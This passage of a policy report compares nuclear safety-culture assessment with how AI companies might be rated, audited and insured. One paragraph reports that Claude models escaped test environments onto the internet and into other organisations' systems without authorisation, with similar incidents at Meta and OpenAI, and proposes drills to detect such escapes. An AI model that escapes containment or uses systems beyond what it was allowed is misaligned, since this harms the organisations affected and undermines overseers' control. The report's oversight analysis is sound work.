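Some of these difficulties come from relying on a questionnaire. It records the safety climate, meaning what employees say about safety at one moment, and assessors often treat that as the culture. Branch and Olson (2011), in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, a report for the NRC, warn that some of the most powerful parts of a culture are assumptions and beliefs that individuals cannot reliably describe and observers cannot easily see in how people behave. A survey can still be useful without capturing the whole culture. If better climate scores go with fewer shutdowns a year later, the survey seems worth having for prediction, though it is less help to a manager who wants to know what to change.

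People also give the answer they think is expected, as the scores for personal responsibility suggest. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking of the plants would stay the same. But staff who fear retaliation have the most reason to exaggerate, so the error could raise scores most at the plants an assessor most needs to find. Assessors can reduce the error somewhat by asking what happens at the plant instead of what the respondent believes, or by hiding which answer is best, as the Dutch researchers did. Neither method helps much when respondents doubt that the survey is anonymous.

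The rarity of severe accidents is a harder problem. No country has had enough meltdowns to test a score against, so researchers use smaller, more frequent events. This is sensible as long as the small events have the same causes as the large ones. At Davis-Besse, the official performance figures were good while the reactor's lid was corroding, and the useful warning signs were in maintenance records that nobody was counting.

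Accident reports are a biased way to fill the gap. The National Academies note, in a study of the offshore industry, that investigators of disasters have frequently named culture as the cause. An investigator who knows that a plant failed can easily see complacency there, and usually hasn't looked for it at plants that were fine. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum investigations, adds that blaming a poor culture may end the search for causes too early. The best protection is evidence that dates from before the accident. At Davis-Besse, for example, the number of engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and managers deferred, at least 11 times, a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. An assessor could have found both facts in 2001, but would have needed to compare the plant with others to know how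 unusual they were.

Survey scores may track safety less closely when a good score brings a reward. Morrow and colleagues mention no reward for doing well in the 2010 survey. If insurance costs had depended on the results, as they do on INPO's grades, managers would have had a reason to coach their staff, and the correlations might well have been weaker. An assessor can reduce this risk by not tying rewards to survey results, or by giving more weight to things that are expensive to fake, such as whether managers delay a restart to finish a repair. The first option conflicts with publishing a rating, because the point of publishing is usually to create a reward.

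Assessors are usually advised to combine methods, and INPO's inspectors already watch people work as well as talking to them. But the methods can give different results. In 2009 Norway's rail regulator required the national rail administration to improve its safety culture as a condition of its three-year safety authorisation, and the administration hired the consultancy DNV to assess that culture. The questionnaire results differed from the interview results, and Rolfsen argues in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* that questionnaires alone are not enough.

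In 2017, Norwegian offshore workers rated the safety culture lower than before, and serious injuries had increased, but the indicators of major accident risk had improved. Havtil's *RNNP* describes how Norway's petroleum safety regulator sent researchers to interview people about the discrepancy. More employees were now worried that recent changes had unintentionally increased the risks. They might have noticed something that the indicators had missed, or they might have been reacting to the changes themselves. A regulator can learn from interviews what people are worried about, but it has to inspect the equipment and the work to find out whether they are right.

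## What have writers on AI taken from the nuclear record, and does it apply?

Nuclear inspectors can watch people who work close to the hazard every day. David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, argues that AI companies lack this closeness, which is much of what makes a safety culture possible. He thinks they still need such a culture, because audits and standards turn into box-ticking where people don't care about safety.

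Manheim's pessimism comes from how people pick up safe habits. They pay attention to a risk when they meet it often or when it could hurt them, but most of the AI harms that concern him are rare, lie in the future and would fall on someone else. Other industries also build their safety cultures around routines such as checklists and drills, which suit present dangers better than ones nobody has seen. AI developers also disagree about what the risks are. Many of their norms come from universities, where few researchers consider the harm their work could do, and from start-ups, which prize speed.

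Nuclear power is more like AI than this contrast suggests, because meltdowns are also rare and much of their damage falls outside the plant. Few operators have faced a severe accident, so the industry has them rehearse one in a simulator. AI companies could do the same, drawing on incidents that have already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A drill could test who notices such an escape and who has the authority to stop the run. Manheim's point about disagreement is harder to answer, because everyone at a reactor knows what a meltdown is, while people at an AI company may not accept that the worst outcomes are possible.

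Manheim expects audits to work best where people already care about safety. But he thinks that in the near term, audits could make it widely known that a company is not taking safety seriously. This aim is more modest than measuring culture and probably more achievable, since a rater can show that a company has no plan for an escaped model without knowing what its staff believe.

### Making one company's accident everyone's expense

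Other writers think money did more for nuclear safety than attitudes. The Substack writer aashishreddy argues that once an accident's damage would exceed everything a company owns, further precautions save it nothing. The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on paying for nuclear accidents, dealt with this by making operators buy as much private insurance as they could get. A pool of insurers provided the cover and sent its own engineers to inspect the plants. If an accident cost more than the cover, every operator had to pay an extra premium, so each could lose money if another ran its reactors badly. In this account, INPO emerged partly for that reason.

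The dates suggest that the shared premiums played a smaller role. Congress added them in 1975, but officials remembered utilities as still isolated from one another in the years before Three Mile Island. It took that accident to get them to inspect one another, although the premiums may have helped keep the inspections going. The insurer that uses INPO's grades also covers a different loss, damage to the utility's own plant. An AI company whose model helps someone attack a hospital may lose nothing of its own, so it has less reason to buy that kind of coverage.

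aashishreddy argues that AI lacks several conditions that nuclear insurance relied on. Insurers could price reactors because the designs were fairly stable and past incidents gave them data, but AI systems change quickly and have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate how often they will happen. Blame is also harder to trace if a model's answer contributes to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. The essay suggests that insurers should assess the whole company, including its internal governance. An insurer who did that would soon need some view of the company's culture.

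*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the courts. American judges can find a company negligent for failing to do what was reasonable, even if nobody else in the industry did it. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by having no working radio receiver aboard. Tugboats commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that ignored a voluntary safety standard might be found negligent. The paper also cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability.

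A company has an incentive to polish a record that lowers its liability, so INSAG's difficulty with paperwork arises here too. Kierans and colleagues recognise this danger, citing a study of Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where there was "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts despite formal compliance. They want AI companies to document how they actually trade one risk against another.

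They also reply to critics, such as Kapoor, who object to nuclear comparisons because nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical limits and discrete catastrophes, and AI doesn't. Their answer is that they are comparing AI with power stations. This answers the objection to arms-race comparisons, but power stations also have clear physical limits, and a meltdown is a discrete catastrophe. The rest of the objection matters more for checking a rating than for making one. Whether staff are afraid to speak up has little to do with physics, but a researcher testing whether that fear predicts trouble needs something like reactor shutdowns to count.

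In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about voluntary cooperation. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and turn them into recommendations for regulators and for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up in 2023. They argue that a voluntary body can use the companies' expertise and resources to reduce risk without burdening firms too heavily.

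INPO supports this only in part, because it had a regulator and an insurer behind it. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, gives two examples of what can happen without them. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities wrote their own voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash across a county in Tennessee.

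### Could AI companies run an INPO?

The same commission concluded, with qualifications, that the oil industry could copy INPO. It examined why the arrangement had worked for nuclear power and how drilling differed. AI companies do well on some of the factors it considered and badly on others.

The commission thought oil companies share a fate because one company's blowout had hurt all of them. AI companies share one to some extent. Incidents at three AI companies preceded a safety accord that six signed. But most utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their territory and gained no customers from a neighbour's accident, while an AI company's customers can switch to a rival within minutes. The accord also has no Chinese or European signatories. INPO included every US nuclear operator from the start, and an AI body that left out DeepSeek or Mistral could do nothing about an accident at the company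 it left out.

Funding is the easiest condition to meet, since the largest AI companies could readily pay for a body of INPO's size. The commission was more concerned with the expertise that money buys. Inspectors have to know at least as much as the people they inspect, so INPO matches the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually can't do. An AI body would have to pay a great deal for good researchers, but it could also borrow them from its members, as INPO does.

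Government control of access is weaker for AI, though it is growing. Neither a utility nor an offshore driller can operate without federal permission, and the commission noted that the government could make membership of a safety body a condition of that permission. AI companies need no such permission. Newsday reports that an executive order of June 2026 lets them volunteer their most advanced systems for up to a month of security vetting before release. In practice the government has gone further. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking ability.

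*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power could also ask whether the company belongs to a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

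The commission contrasted nuclear power, which had a small number of known reactor designs at fixed sites, with the oil industry, which kept moving to new places and new equipment. AI looks more like oil in this respect, because the systems that inspectors learn about one year may be out of use the next. Still, AI companies share some faults, as the escapes from test environments show, and INPO's practice of passing on one plant's lesson without naming the plant would suit such cases well. Many signs of culture also don't depend on the technology. For example, an inspector can ask any company how long a known problem has gone without a fix.

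Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. A US offshore regulator warned the commission that oil companies might refuse inspections that exposed confidential methods to competitors. Staff on loan from competitors make up much of an INPO team, and on a similar team at an AI company they could learn things worth a great deal to their employers. AI companies are already nervous about leaks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. An AI body could keep visiting staff away from training methods and let them look only at how the company handles incidents and concerns, but they would then probably miss some of the best evidence about safety.

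The commission also wrote that oil executives would need assurance that their joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. AI executives now have a concrete reason to want the same assurance. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies on 18 September 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and say they did so largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly agreed.

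The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and they don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their claim may well fail, since executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily made an agreement with one another.

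Inspecting and grading companies is different from agreeing on how fast they should develop AI. But INPO also persuaded utilities to delay starting plants until they had fixed safety problems. If competitors' staff persuaded an AI company to postpone a model, that would look a lot like collective restraint. Amodei anticipated this difficulty in his essay, and Huamani quotes his suggestion that the government mediate "or at least enable" talks between the companies. Such government involvement seems almost necessary for an INPO-like body.

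### What an outside rater can see

Raters of AI companies currently have much less to work with than INPO does. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes letter grades for the leading developers about twice a year. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

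Seven volunteer experts, including Trager, graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public material, such as policy documents, research papers and news articles, and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the questionnaire for the first time in the previous edition. Unlike the Index's reviewers, who judge from documents, an INPO team spends two weeks at a plant watching people work.

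Culture is not one of the Index's six domains. The nearest is probably governance and accountability, which has four indicators, while information sharing has ten. Companies answer the questionnaire themselves, and it covers practices, processes and structures, so it doesn't show what ordinary employees think. The Index therefore mostly grades what companies do and publish. Openness earns a company marks under information sharing and also gives reviewers more to credit in other domains. A secretive company with careful staff could therefore score lower than an open one with careless staff, although openness may itself be a sign of a healthy culture.

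The Index does record some behaviour that bears on culture. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the companies' voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. When a company abandons a burdensome promise under competition, that is fairly direct evidence of how much weight its leaders give to safety. But staff further down may have argued against the change, and a reviewer who reads only the new policy can't tell.

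Small changes in the Index deserve little weight. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions, but the companies in fifth, sixth and seventh place scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Meta, in fourth place with 1.32, has a larger lead over the companies below it.

INPO keeps its grades from the public so that staff will speak freely, while the Future of Life Institute publishes the Index's grades to pressure companies through their reputations. The Index relies little on confidential testimony, so publishing the grades does little to reduce candour. A rater who wanted to interview employees would face the same problem as INPO, because employees may speak less freely if the grades are public.

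### The auditors of 2026

Outside auditors may soon see more. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It commits each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met the government's AI task force in December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027.

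Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The auditors' stated task does not include culture. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reports the wording closely, they are to assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do that without asking employees whether it is safe to report a problem.

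Even so, a good auditor would find evidence of safety culture. The accord calls for companies to fix the problems that their checks reveal, so there should be records of how long the repairs took and who delayed them. NRC inspectors judge plants partly on how they fix the problems they find. Outsiders may never learn what the auditors find, because the published commitments set no date for releasing a report.

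The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. These meetings are the part of the accord most like INPO, but they lack the visits by people from other companies and the grades shared with other chief executives that made INPO effective.

European policy addresses culture more directly. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, people being able to challenge decisions about risk, and employees saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. The list resembles INSAG's signs of 1991, and neither sets a score that would separate a healthy culture from a poor one. The company would also normally run the survey itself, and it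 has an obvious interest in the result.

### Resignations and complaints

Employees sometimes speak up without a survey. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He also called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, and OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

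Robinson mainly criticizes OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which he says "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable. INPO also learns from failures, but from small ones, and it expects other plants to act before a large one happens. Robinson's argument is strong if the failures are getting bigger, but somewhat weaker if most remain small enough to learn from. People outside OpenAI can examine it without deciding how typical his experience was.

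The resignation is much less useful as a measurement of culture. The NRC can use allegations because it counts them for every plant, so an unusual number stands out. Nobody keeps a comparable count for AI companies. A resignation reaches the public only if the person can afford to leave, is willing to talk and interests a journalist, and OpenAI interests journalists more than most companies do. A company whose staff sign strict confidentiality agreements might produce no public critics.

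Counting resignations also leaves out employees who are worried but stay. In the nuclear survey, plants whose staff reported a more questioning attitude had fewer allegations, but researchers could find this pattern only because they had both figures for dozens of plants. The same comparison would not work with a handful of AI companies and one or two prominent departures.

A regulator could start collecting better data. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the federal task force gave one of its members the job of establishing incident reporting. Incidents are different from staff concerns, so the government would have to open a separate channel for staff concerns, protect the people who use it and count reports the same way for each company. It would still have to work out whether a low count means that staff are content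 or that they are afraid to report.

Questionnaires can show a rater problems that an overall verdict leaves out. The drilling company Transocean commissioned a survey of its crews in March 2010, and the researchers reached the Deepwater Horizon about five weeks before the blowout. They judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", yet 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. *Changing Business as Usual* gives no figures for the other three rigs in the survey, so 46% may have been ordinary for the company.
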